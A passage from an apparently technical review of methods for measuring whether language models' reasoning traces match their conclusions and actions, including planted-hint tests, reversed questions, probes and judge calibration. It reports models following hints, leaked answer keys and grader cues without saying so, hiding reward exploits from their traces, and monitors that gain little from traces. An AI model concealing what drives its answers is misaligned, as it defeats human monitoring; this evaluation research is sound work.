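5. Compute Somers' D separately for each kind of damage and for the natural errors. Compare it with the D of something trivial, such as the length of the trace.
6. Set any cut-off on half of the data and test it on the other half. Report accuracy on flawed and sound traces separately, with intervals. If a judge catches 40 of 50 flawed traces, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 69% to 91%.
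7. Repeat the check when the model, the task or the judge changes.

The two error rates from step 6 can also be used to correct the share of traces that a judge flags as flawed. Suppose a judge flags 80% of flawed traces and 10% of sound ones, and then flags 24% of a new set. The estimated share of flawed traces is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new set, and ProcessBench's results suggest they will differ if the new problems are harder.

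## Checking that reasoning, conclusions and actions agree

A metric can approve every step of a trace even if the model then does something else. Evaluators can catch this by treating the path from evidence to action as a chain and checking each link separately:

| Link | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence to thought | Does the thought agree with what the model was given or has observed? | The bakery sold 70 rolls, but the thought uses 60 |
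| Thought to stated conclusion | Does the conclusion follow from the thought? | The thought derives 26 rolls at two to a bag, then concludes "15 bags" |
| Conclusion to action or answer | Does the model do what it concluded? | The model concludes "13 bags" and enters 15 |
| Answer to related answer | Can the answers to related questions all be true? | In separate conversations, the model answers yes to "more than 12 bags?" and yes to "12 bags or fewer?" |

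The first link concerns groundedness, and the next two concern validity and coherence. Checking the last link means comparing separate responses, which can reveal a problem even when each response looks sound by itself.

A developer could not tell from a single score for the whole chain whether an agent misreads its evidence, reasons badly or fails to carry out its decisions. These faults need different fixes, and two of them can cancel out and produce the right action.

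### A poker agent that breaks its own rule

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested the middle two links on language models playing Texas Hold'em poker. The decisions depend on equity, which is the player's estimated chance of winning the pot, and pot odds, which are the cost of calling (matching the current bet) divided by the pot plus that cost. If a call costs 10 chips and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167, so calling is profitable on average when the player's equity is above 0.167.

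In the main diagnostic test, the agent had to write four labelled lines before its action. This is one response from Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Label | What the agent must write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EQUITY | Its estimate of its equity | 0.42 |
| POT_ODDS | The pot odds | 0.167 |
| RULE | Fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, otherwise call | Restated correctly |
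| DECISION | Fold, check, call or raise | Call |

The rule requires a raise, because 0.42 is well above 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, but the agent said the hand's "marginal strength" did not justify raising. Its numbers were plausible and it carried out its decision, so the only error was in the step from its reasoning to its conclusion.

Wang next checked whether the conclusion matched the action, comparing two programs for extracting the conclusion. One searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match. The other read only the DECISION line. The table shows how often the conclusion contradicted the action and, in brackets, the share of responses each program could extract a conclusion from.

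| Model | Free text | DECISION line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% (51%) | 0.7% (95%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% (76%) | 1.8% (100%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few readable | 1.4% (62%) |

Most of the apparent inconsistency came from the first program. For example, a search for the last match may return "call" from "Raising looks best, although it would be safer to call". The comparison is cleaner for Flash-Lite, because Haiku's lower figure seems to come from a separate and much larger run.

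The labelled line also makes the test easier to pass, because the agent writes it just before the action and only has to repeat one word. If the agent switches to a different answer during its reasoning, the mismatch is now between the reasoning and the labelled conclusion, which this test does not compare.

That earlier link was much weaker. Haiku produced 1,928 fully labelled decisions, and 62.1% of them matched a reference action, which came from applying nearly the same rule to an equity estimate from 500 simulated deals. Wang sorted most of the mismatches by cause:

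| Cause | Haiku (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity more than 0.15 from the simulated value | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Plausible numbers, but a decision that breaks the rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In 99.5% of the 218 times Haiku broke a rule, it acted too cautiously, calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Few of these were near misses, as the stated equity exceeded the raising threshold by 0.19 on average. Wang concludes that hedging overrode the calculation. However, raising is the boldest action available, so any departure from it is cautious. If the rule required a raise in nearly every hand, almost all violations would be cautious whatever their cause.

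A follow-up experiment gives better evidence. Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and leave out remarks about the quality of the hand. Haiku then broke the rule in 6.8% of decisions, down from 13.9%, and matched the reference in 68.8%, up from 60.6%. It could therefore have followed the rule more often in the original experiment. The new prompt also stressed that the agent "MUST raise" above the threshold, so the ban on those remarks may not explain all of the improvement.

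These results do not show that the agent played better, because the reference is a simple threshold rule. A good player would also consider position and later rounds of betting, and calling with an equity of 0.42 against several opponents may be sensible. As Wang points out, checking whether a decision broke a rule requires only the agent's own numbers, not the reference. But the percentages by cause do depend on the reference, because Wang classified only the decisions that differed from it. The prompt also supplied the rule's wording, so the agent was disobeying an instruction it had copied rather than a principle of its own.

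### Conclusions without a label

Most agents do not write a labelled decision, so the evaluator has to infer one. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, did this for agents that operate mobile phones. A second model reads the thought cₙ at step n and predicts the action it implies, f(cₙ). The evaluator then compares both f(cₙ) and the executed action aₙ with the correct action aₙ*. This gives two rates:

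- execution gap: the share of steps where f(cₙ) = aₙ* but aₙ ≠ aₙ*, so the thought was right and the action wrong
- reasoning gap: the share of steps where aₙ = aₙ* but f(cₙ) ≠ aₙ*, so the action was right and the thought wrong

Execution gaps were the more common of the two, and they remained sizable even in the largest models. But the second model may inflate their measured rate. It receives the screenshot and the history as well as the thought, because a phrase like "tap the button below" means little without them. It can therefore infer the right action from the screen even when the thought is vague, and the evaluator will credit the thought.

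The scheme also overlooks some disagreements. Suppose the correct action is to tap "Send", the thought implies "Back" and the agent taps "Delete". Dong and colleagues count both the thought and the action as wrong, but don't record that they contradict each other. An evaluator interested only in agreement can compare f(cₙ) with aₙ directly, without knowing the correct action.

### Link checks for search agents

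A search agent alternates between thinking, querying a search engine and reading the results. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines three "faithfulness" checks for such agents, but all three compare only visible text.

*Information-Think* measures whether the thought after a search makes proper use of the results, and an LLM judge assesses this. *Think-Search* measures whether each query follows from a need for information in the thought before it. Either an LLM judge or an entailment model can score it. *Think-Answer* measures whether the last thought supports the final answer. The simplest test is to check whether that thought contains the answer's text.

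These are the results for four agents on HotpotQA, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge for the first two checks and the text search for the third:

| Agent (7B models) | Correct answers | Information-Think | Think-Search | Think-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 56.4% | 81.7% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6% | 23.6% | 82.7% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 58.6% | 80.8% | 91.2% |
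| DeSA | 42.4% | 16.0% | 25.6% | 48.5% |

These agents have nearly the same accuracy but differ more on the link checks. Zhou and colleagues write that all the agents scored highly on Think-Search, which is hard to reconcile with DeSA's score of 25.6%.

The second row shows that a small change in training can break a link without affecting accuracy. Developers had given this version of Search-R1 an extra reward for following the required format. It often made its next query without discussing what it had found, and tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer. Its last thought then named something it still needed to find out. The low Think-Answer score therefore reflects missing conclusions more than contradictory ones.

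Search-R1's Think-Answer score also depends on the choice of test, falling from 77.4% to 46.1% when an entailment model replaced the text search. Zhou and colleagues found that the entailment model often rejected sound thought-answer pairs because the answers were so short. But the text search would wrongly pass a thought that mentions the answer only to rule it out.

The team then used the checks as rewards. Rewarding Information-Think raised its average score over seven question sets from 60.8% to 69.7%, and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same small judge model supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the agent may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. When the reward applied from the start of training, the score reached 76.6% but accuracy was only 43.3%.

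### Thinking and final answers in vision-language models

Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for a correct final answer without evaluating the thinking before it. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects models that reason about images. They used GPT-5 as a judge to extract the thinking's conclusion and the final answer from each response and compare them. A response counts as inconsistent if the two differ or if the thinking reaches no conclusion. The inconsistency rate is the number of inconsistent responses divided by the number of valid ones.

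The table gives the rates after training. CVBench tests visual perception, the next two sets test mathematics and the last two contain puzzles.

| Model | CVBench | MathVision | MathVista | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 17.8% | 47.0% | 74.9% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.6% | 10.8% | 16.1% | 30.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.4% | 25.5% | 10.1% | 32.7% | 31.5% |
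| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1% | 15.8% | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a consistency reward | 7.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% | 3.4% | 2.5% |

The judge marked the smallest model as inconsistent on every PuzzleVQA question, yet the model answered 51% of them correctly. It probably did not contradict itself every time. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may write empty or incomplete reasoning, which the judge would also count as inconsistent. Evaluators should report contradictions and missing conclusions separately, because only a contradiction gives the reader a wrong answer.

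When the thinking and the answer disagreed, the answer was more often the correct one, as one would expect from training that rewards only answers. Forcing these models to give the answer their thinking implied would therefore have made them less accurate.

The consistency reward in the last row came from a small classifier that judged whether the thinking supported the answer. Across the four models and five tests, the reward reduced inconsistency in 17 of 20 cases and raised accuracy in 15. A model could earn some of this reward by restating its answer at the end of the thinking, so a lower inconsistency rate does not prove that the answer depends on the reasoning.

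*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* followed a similar model through training and found that consistency generally fell as accuracy rose. Results varied widely between repeated runs, so a single run is weak evidence of a trend. All three judge models agreed on 89% to 94% of responses, so one unreliable judge is unlikely to have produced the decline. Closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much more consistent than the open ones.

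### Asking the same question in reverse

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The first trace seems sound on its own, but the second casts doubt on it.

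Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested this with 4,834 pairs of questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They took facts such as locations and film release dates, removed obscure items, and paired items with close but distinct values. They asked each comparison in both directions, so the correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other. A language model screened out ambiguous pairs, and the team revised this filter through five rounds of manual inspection.

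A model answers each question ten times. Some contradictions will be random, so Arcuschin and colleagues count a pair only if it meets three conditions:

1. Accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points. This is equivalent to at least 15 of the 20 responses giving the same answer, yes or no.
2. Across all questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model's answers lean towards yes or no by at least five percentage points.
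3. The question with lower accuracy is the one whose correct answer goes against that lean.

Suppose a model answers yes to 9 of 10 copies of one question, where yes is correct, and to 8 of 10 copies of its reverse, where no is correct. Its accuracy is 90% and 20%, a difference of 70 points. If its answers to that type of question also lean towards yes, the pair counts. These are some of the 2025 results:

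| Model | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

All these models are now old, so the table is weak evidence about current ones. The method still works on any model that answers questions, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

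The lowest rates are close to the limit of what the test can detect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate represents two pairs, and DeepSeek R1's about 18. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that around 2% of the pairs, or nearly 100, are still ambiguous. Most of these may never meet the three conditions, but a few that did could make up much of such a small total. Before the team improved its filter, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%. When the team collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the contradictory pairs still qualified.

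Refusals also affect the contradiction rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly less consistent when it could think for longer, because it began answering questions it had previously declined for lack of information. Evaluators should therefore report the refusal rate alongside the contradiction rate.

A contradictory pair suggests that something absent from the traces, such as a tendency to answer yes, influenced the answers. Alternatively, the wording may change which facts the model recalls. In about half of the contradictory pairs (the median across models), the model changed its facts but not its type of argument, which fits either explanation. In a median of 18%, it used the same facts and changed only the argument, so differences in recall cannot explain those contradictions.

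### Correct information that the actions do not use

An agent can also act badly even when the model contains the information it needs. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) call this the "knowing-doing gap" in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They narrowed it in simple choice problems and tic-tac-toe with reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning.

Researchers look for unused information by training a probe, a small model that predicts a fact about the environment from the language model's internal activations. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this in two-player, two-action games where the model had to infer its opponent's fixed strategy from past rounds. The probes usually estimated the opponent's strategy better than the model did when asked. The researchers then calculated the best response to the probe's estimate, the action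 with the highest expected payoff if that estimate is right.

The best response beat the model's own play in about 95% of games, but this count includes small gains. A more informative figure is that Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play.

Some of that shortfall comes from misjudging the payoffs rather than from failing to use beliefs about the opponent. If payoffs are independent and random, then in half of all such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. Choosing the other action in those games is a mistake regardless of what the model believes about the opponent. The prompt also told the model to reply with a single letter, so these results describe choices made without written reasoning.

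In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared choices before and after reasoning. The model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key and reach a goal in a small grid. In three example failures, it chose a direction that it correctly identified as blocked when queried separately.

Their measure of the gap is

R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))],

where a is the chosen action, T(s, a) is the state it leads to, g is the value of that state to the agent, and E averages over the states the probe considers possible. If the best action has an expected value of 2.0 and the chosen one 1.5, R is 0.5. Across 3,194 decisions, the average fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The probes located the agent less accurately after reasoning, so better knowledge of its position does not seem to explain the change.

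The evidence for this improvement is fragile. The researchers had to infer the values g from the agent's own choices, and their value models predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it. Guessing among the four actions would get 25% right. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each stage, so the two averages may not be on the same scale.

Probes show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model can use it. When Sobotka and colleagues shifted the activations towards a different belief about the opponent, the model's play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

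### Why agreement does not prove faithfulness

Robotics researchers have often tested only whether a robot's actions match its plan. *Do What You Say* (2025), for example, defines a robot's "faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between its written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that this test is too weak, and that even agreement between reasoning, conclusions and actions would not prove faithfulness.

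Their driving models describe the scene, justify a move, name a manoeuvre and then output a trajectory. A trace τ is consistent only if it passes every check:

F(τ) = ∏ R(u, v),

where R(u, v) is 1 if the later part v agrees with the earlier part u, and 0 if not. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged five such pairs, and its verdicts matched those of most human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases. The table compares a model that the team trained only for accurate trajectories with one that it also trained for consistency.

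| Link | Accuracy only | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Scene to description | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Description to justification | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Justification to manoeuvre | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre to trajectory | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Justification to trajectory | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| Whole trace | 43.4% | 61.4% |

Failures tend to occur in the same traces, so an evaluator can't calculate the last row by multiplying the others. If failures were independent, the first model would pass all five checks only 16% of the time, which is much lower than the actual figure.

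The argument that consistency is necessary starts from a strict definition of faithfulness, in which the scene can influence the trajectory only through the written steps, so each step must contain everything the next one needs. When the team added a cyclist to the scene, one model wrote that it should slow down, but its trajectory sped up. Under this definition, something other than the written decision must have determined the speed.

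A model's explanation can match its trajectory without having produced it, because the model could compute the trajectory directly from the camera image and write a matching explanation alongside it. The bakery trace that left out the answer-key note would also have passed every check.

Foutter and colleagues' proof that faithfulness requires consistency assumes that each step a faithful model derives agrees in meaning with the one before it. This excludes mistakes that a faithful model could make, such as the subtraction error in the bakery trace. The poker agent that called because of its hand's "marginal strength" may also have given its true reason. A trace whose conclusion doesn't follow from the preceding thoughts can therefore be an accurate record of bad reasoning. An action that contradicts the stated conclusion is much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, provided that the evaluator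 has read the conclusion correctly.

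## Planting hints to see whether the trace reports them

An evaluator can look for omissions like the unmentioned answer key in the bakery trace by planting a hint. If the answer changes, the evaluator knows at least one thing the trace should mention.

### The procedure

The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Pick a different option as the target, and ask again with a hint that points to it, such as "A professor thinks the answer is B."
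3. Keep the case only if the answer moves to the target.
4. Count the kept traces that acknowledge the hint, and divide by the number of kept cases.

The result is a verbalization rate, although most papers call it a faithfulness rate. The hint usually points to a wrong option, because a model that switches to the right answer may have solved the problem this time.

Step 3 is needed because a model that ignores a hint has no influence to report. With this step, the rate doesn't measure how often the model follows hints, so evaluators should report that separately. A system can even reach a perfect rate without mentioning hints more often. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), a second model checks whether the explanation credits the hint. If it doesn't, the system removes the hint and asks again, so the uncredited cases drop out of the count. This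 is still a real gain, because the hint no longer decides those answers.

### Correcting for chance

Some answers would change for reasons unrelated to what the hint says. Model outputs are partly random, and any extra text in the prompt can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely. In these cases the hint's content had no influence for the trace to report, so counting the trace as an omission makes the measured reporting rate too low.

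Switches to options that the hint did not recommend give an estimate of the problem. Suppose each question has n options, s answers move to the target, and o answers move to some other option. Apart from the original answer and the target, there are n − 2 options. If chance favours no option, about o/(n − 2) of the moves to the target are also due to chance. If m traces acknowledge the hint, the corrected rate is

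V = m / (s − o/(n − 2)).

For example, in a test of 1,000 four-option questions, 300 answers move to the target when the hint is added and 40 move to one of the other two options, so about 20 of the 300 are chance moves. If 120 traces acknowledge the hint, the raw rate is 120/300, or 40%, and the corrected rate is 120/280, or 43%. The formula assumes that none of the 20 chance traces mentions the hint. If all 20 did, the rate would be 100/280, or 36%.

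The correction is small here because the hint is strong. If only 30 answers moved to the target under a weak hint and 40 moved to other options, chance would explain about 20 of the 30, and the raw rate would mean very little.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so the model is not equally likely to choose each one by chance. It is more reliable to ask the unhinted question several times and count how often the model chooses the target answer. Adding a neutral sentence about as long as the hint also controls for the effect of extra text.

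### The early studies

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, testing GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems that were difficult for models at the time. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples whose correct answer was always option A. In the other, the user suggested an answer but asked for the model's opinion.

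One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. With ordinary examples, Claude explained that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer and answered "plausible". When the answer to every example was A, it wrote that the phrase is not common in soccer and chose A, "implausible".

These biases reduced accuracy by up to 36%. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias. They also found that almost all of the lost accuracy came from models switching to the suggested answer, rather than from the models becoming more erratic.

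The same paper tested an influence that the experimenters had not planted. They gave GPT-3.5 a story about a Black man and a White woman, one asking about prices and the other fidgeting with their pockets, and asked who was trying to buy drugs. The model chose the man, citing his questions about prices. When the experimenters swapped the two behaviours, it chose him again and cited his fidgeting. Neither explanation acknowledged that a racial stereotype might have influenced the answer.

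Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to models trained to write long reasoning traces. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the study used six types of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome raised acknowledgement rates a little before they levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

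### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The last two columns of the table give the share of traces that acknowledged the hint according to two classifiers. One was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the answer depended on the hint. The other was a pipeline that searched for phrases indicating acknowledgment and sent the remaining traces to three judge models.

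| Hint | What the model saw | Answers moved | Sonnet | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical information | The answer, obtained by unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| Grader hacking | The answer that the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Sycophancy | The opinion of a Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A data tag containing an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
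| Consistency | A claim that the model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Visual pattern | Options reordered to put the target first | 186 | – | – |

Across all the text hints, Sonnet's rate was 69.7%. Models' rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size. Unlike Anthropic's study, Young found no consistent link between a model's typical trace length and its rate.

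Young suggests three reasons why DeepSeek-R1 scored so far above the 39% Anthropic had measured: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the judges used different criteria.

Young's formula has no correction for chance, which matters most for the weakest hints. Suppose that all 186 moves under the reordering hint were due to chance, and that chance affected every hint equally. Chance would then account for 29% of the moves under the consistency hint, and Sonnet's rate for that hint could be as high as 50% instead of 35.5%. The rate for unethical information would rise only from 79% to 84%, so the gap between the two hints would shrink but not disappear.

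An evaluator who sees only the final response would miss most acknowledgements of the hint. A keyword search found mentions of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of traces and in none of its responses. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a model that responded briefly may just have been following instructions.

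### Three classifiers, three rates

Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compares classifiers on the 10,276 traces where a text hint changed the model's answer. It adds a third classifier, the phrase search used alone. The table shows the rates overall and for four of the twelve models.

| Model | Phrase search | Pipeline (rank) | Sonnet (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
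| All twelve | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% (1) | 68.3% (7) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% (2) | 89.9% (1) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% (9) | 81.0% (3) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% (12) | 39.7% (12) |

The pipeline ranks Qwen3.5-27B first and Sonnet ranks it seventh, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The rank correlation over all twelve models is 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. The rankings are stable only near the top and bottom, although *Lie to Me* describes them as stable.

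Most of the disagreement concerns sycophancy and consistency hints. For sycophancy, the pipeline accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that the pipeline rejected. Agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.06. *Lie to Me* concludes that models are least open about social pressure, meaning the professor's opinion and their own supposed earlier answer. That conclusion depends on using Sonnet's classifications, because under the pipeline's, models acknowledged the professor's opinion more often than any other hint.

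### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

The classifiers disagree mainly because they apply different standards. A model might write in its trace that the professor suggested B, then analyse the chemistry and conclude that it also leads to B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet rejects it because the trace presents the hint as incidental and the analysis as the reason for choosing B.

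If a trace mentions the hint but claims that the model reached B independently, the mention is enough for a monitor looking for suspicious inputs, but not for someone who wants to know why the model chose B. The model had given a different answer before it saw the hint, so unless the switch was due to chance, the claim is misleading. An evaluator can preserve this distinction by labeling each trace as not mentioning the hint, mentioning it without crediting it, or saying that it affected the answer.

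The pipeline mixes these standards. It accepts any trace with a matching phrase, but asks its judges whether the remaining traces depend on the hint. The judges saw only 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens, while the median trace length varied by model and reached 3,818 tokens. They could have missed acknowledgements in the text they weren't shown.

Sonnet's judgments are not always convincing either. When a trace called an answer "most consistent with the expected format", Sonnet counted this as a reference to the hidden answer key. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which classifier is more accurate. It recommends publishing the full judge prompt and reporting the range of results across at least two classifiers.

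The prompt should also specify how to treat doubtful cases. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) counts a cue as verbalized only if the trace names it and states an intention to adapt the answer to it. Its judge must answer "not verbalized" when uncertain, which lowers the reported verbalization rate.

### Counting every hinted trial

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran 9,154 trials on eleven models. Under an ordinary prompt, models acknowledged the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the average only to 21.8%.

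These rates cover all trials with a hint, including those where the model ignored it. A model that disregards a false tag and answers correctly has not hidden a reason for its answer. Mehta nevertheless concludes that about 80% of influences go unreported. The paper's own counts suggest a much smaller problem. In the main experiment, models chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint in 382 trials. All of these must come from the two conditions above, because every trace in the only other condition counted as an acknowledgement. That makes 382 of 3,819 trials, or 10%.

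Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and under the ordinary prompt 99.4% said yes. Mehta interprets this as proof that they saw the hints and deliberately left them out. But the question came in the same conversation, so a model could have looked back and recognized the hint only then. The answer shows that the model can find the hint when asked, but it is weak evidence of what happened the first time. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because Mehta puts 317 trials in a category for models that followed the hint and denied it afterwards, while the reported confirmation rates allow only about 33 denials.

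In the remaining condition, the prompt told models to look for hints and report them. Acknowledgement rose to 100%, but models also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. Much of this may be due to the detector, which looked for words such as "hint", "tag" and "notice". If it also scored these trials, it would have counted a truthful "I notice no hints" as a report. Nobody checked its output by hand. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 43.6% without the instruction and 27.7% with it, although the conditions did not use matched questions.

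### Cues in messages and in tool results

Emails, documents and search results also influence an agent. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACE-Eval, a test for studying these influences with questions that have no single right answer. One question concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative.

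The cue appears as the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It either states the preference in a summary or leaves the model to infer it from raw material, such as emails or browsing history. The researchers wrote the tool call into the transcript, so the test does not depend on whether a model would have looked for the information.

A judge that sees only the trace decides whether it states an intention to tailor the answer. Another call to the same judge model, which sees only the answer, decides whether it follows the preference. From these labels, Gema and colleagues calculate three rates:

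- cue-following rate (CFR): the share of answers that follow the preference
- verbalized commitment rate (VCR): among those answers, the share whose trace states the intention
- unverbalized adoption rate (UAR): the share of all answers that follow the preference without such a statement, or CFR × (1 − VCR)

If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of their traces state the intention to do so, UAR is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. Unlike VCR alone, UAR shows how often a reader would encounter an answer that follows the cue with a trace that omits the intention. The OLMo models, for example, rarely stated an intention to follow cues from tools, but their UAR was low because they also rarely followed those cues.

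All 15 open-weight models stated the intention more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, and more often when the cue was explicit. UAR was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for tool cues on every model. A second judge from another company gave higher VCRs for every model, but the main findings were the same. Comparisons between conditions seem to depend less on the choice of judge than the absolute rates do.

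Chance is harder to rule out here than in a multiple-choice test. Each preference has two sides, and an answer may match the user's side without any influence from the cue. The pooled CFR was between 0.43 and 0.58, which is about what random choice between two sides would produce. But many answers may fit neither side, and the OLMo results suggest that chance matches occur less than half the time. The study excludes cases where the model took a firm position without the cue, but this does not show which side the model would have taken in the remaining cases if it had to choose. The dataset contains opposite cues for every scenario, so comparing the answers to each pair would give a better estimate of how many the cue changed.

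Changing the instructions did not reliably help. One prompt told models to attribute each piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool and user cues on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unverbalized adoption rose for user cues, so the smaller gap was not an improvement.

The difference also affects automated monitoring. GPT-5.6-Luna detected tailored answers with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73. Adding the reasoning trace to the rest of the transcript improved AUROC by 0.010 to 0.019 for user cues, but had no detectable benefit for tool cues.

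### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating these rates as measures of faithfulness. A written explanation has to compress a computation spread over many components, so the trace may describe part of the real process accurately and leave out the rest. They call this incompleteness and argue that the hint test miscounts it as unfaithfulness.

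As evidence, they report that a standard hint test on three small models classed at least 80% of the relevant traces as unfaithful. Tests that alter the trace or the model classed many of the same traces as faithful, including more than half of them for some models.

They then asked whether a model that omits the hint once would mention it on another attempt. They sampled 128 responses per question and defined

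faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where n is the number of responses that move to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula gives the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions the hint.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata or in black squares that marked an option, the small models' scores barely rose with k. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that traces often omit the professor's opinion because they are incomplete. They argue that if models were only occasionally faithful by luck, the scores should rise similarly for every hint.

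This argument is weak, because faithful@k grows quickly even when mentions are rare. If 4 of 40 responses mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.88. A constant 13% chance of mentioning the professor would produce a score of almost 0.9 at k = 16, and a chance near zero would produce the flat curves for the other hints. The results therefore show that models mention some hints more often than others, which the ordinary rate also shows. They do not show why a particular response left the hint out.

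The paper's abstract attributes much of the omission to tight token limits, but the experiment sampled more traces, not longer ones. A reader also normally gets one trace, not 16. The judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of all the traces that mentioned it. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of traces that don't mention the hint, it will flag at least one in a set of 16 such traces 56% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their other two tests on traces without any of the hint's words, but that check did not cover faithful@k.

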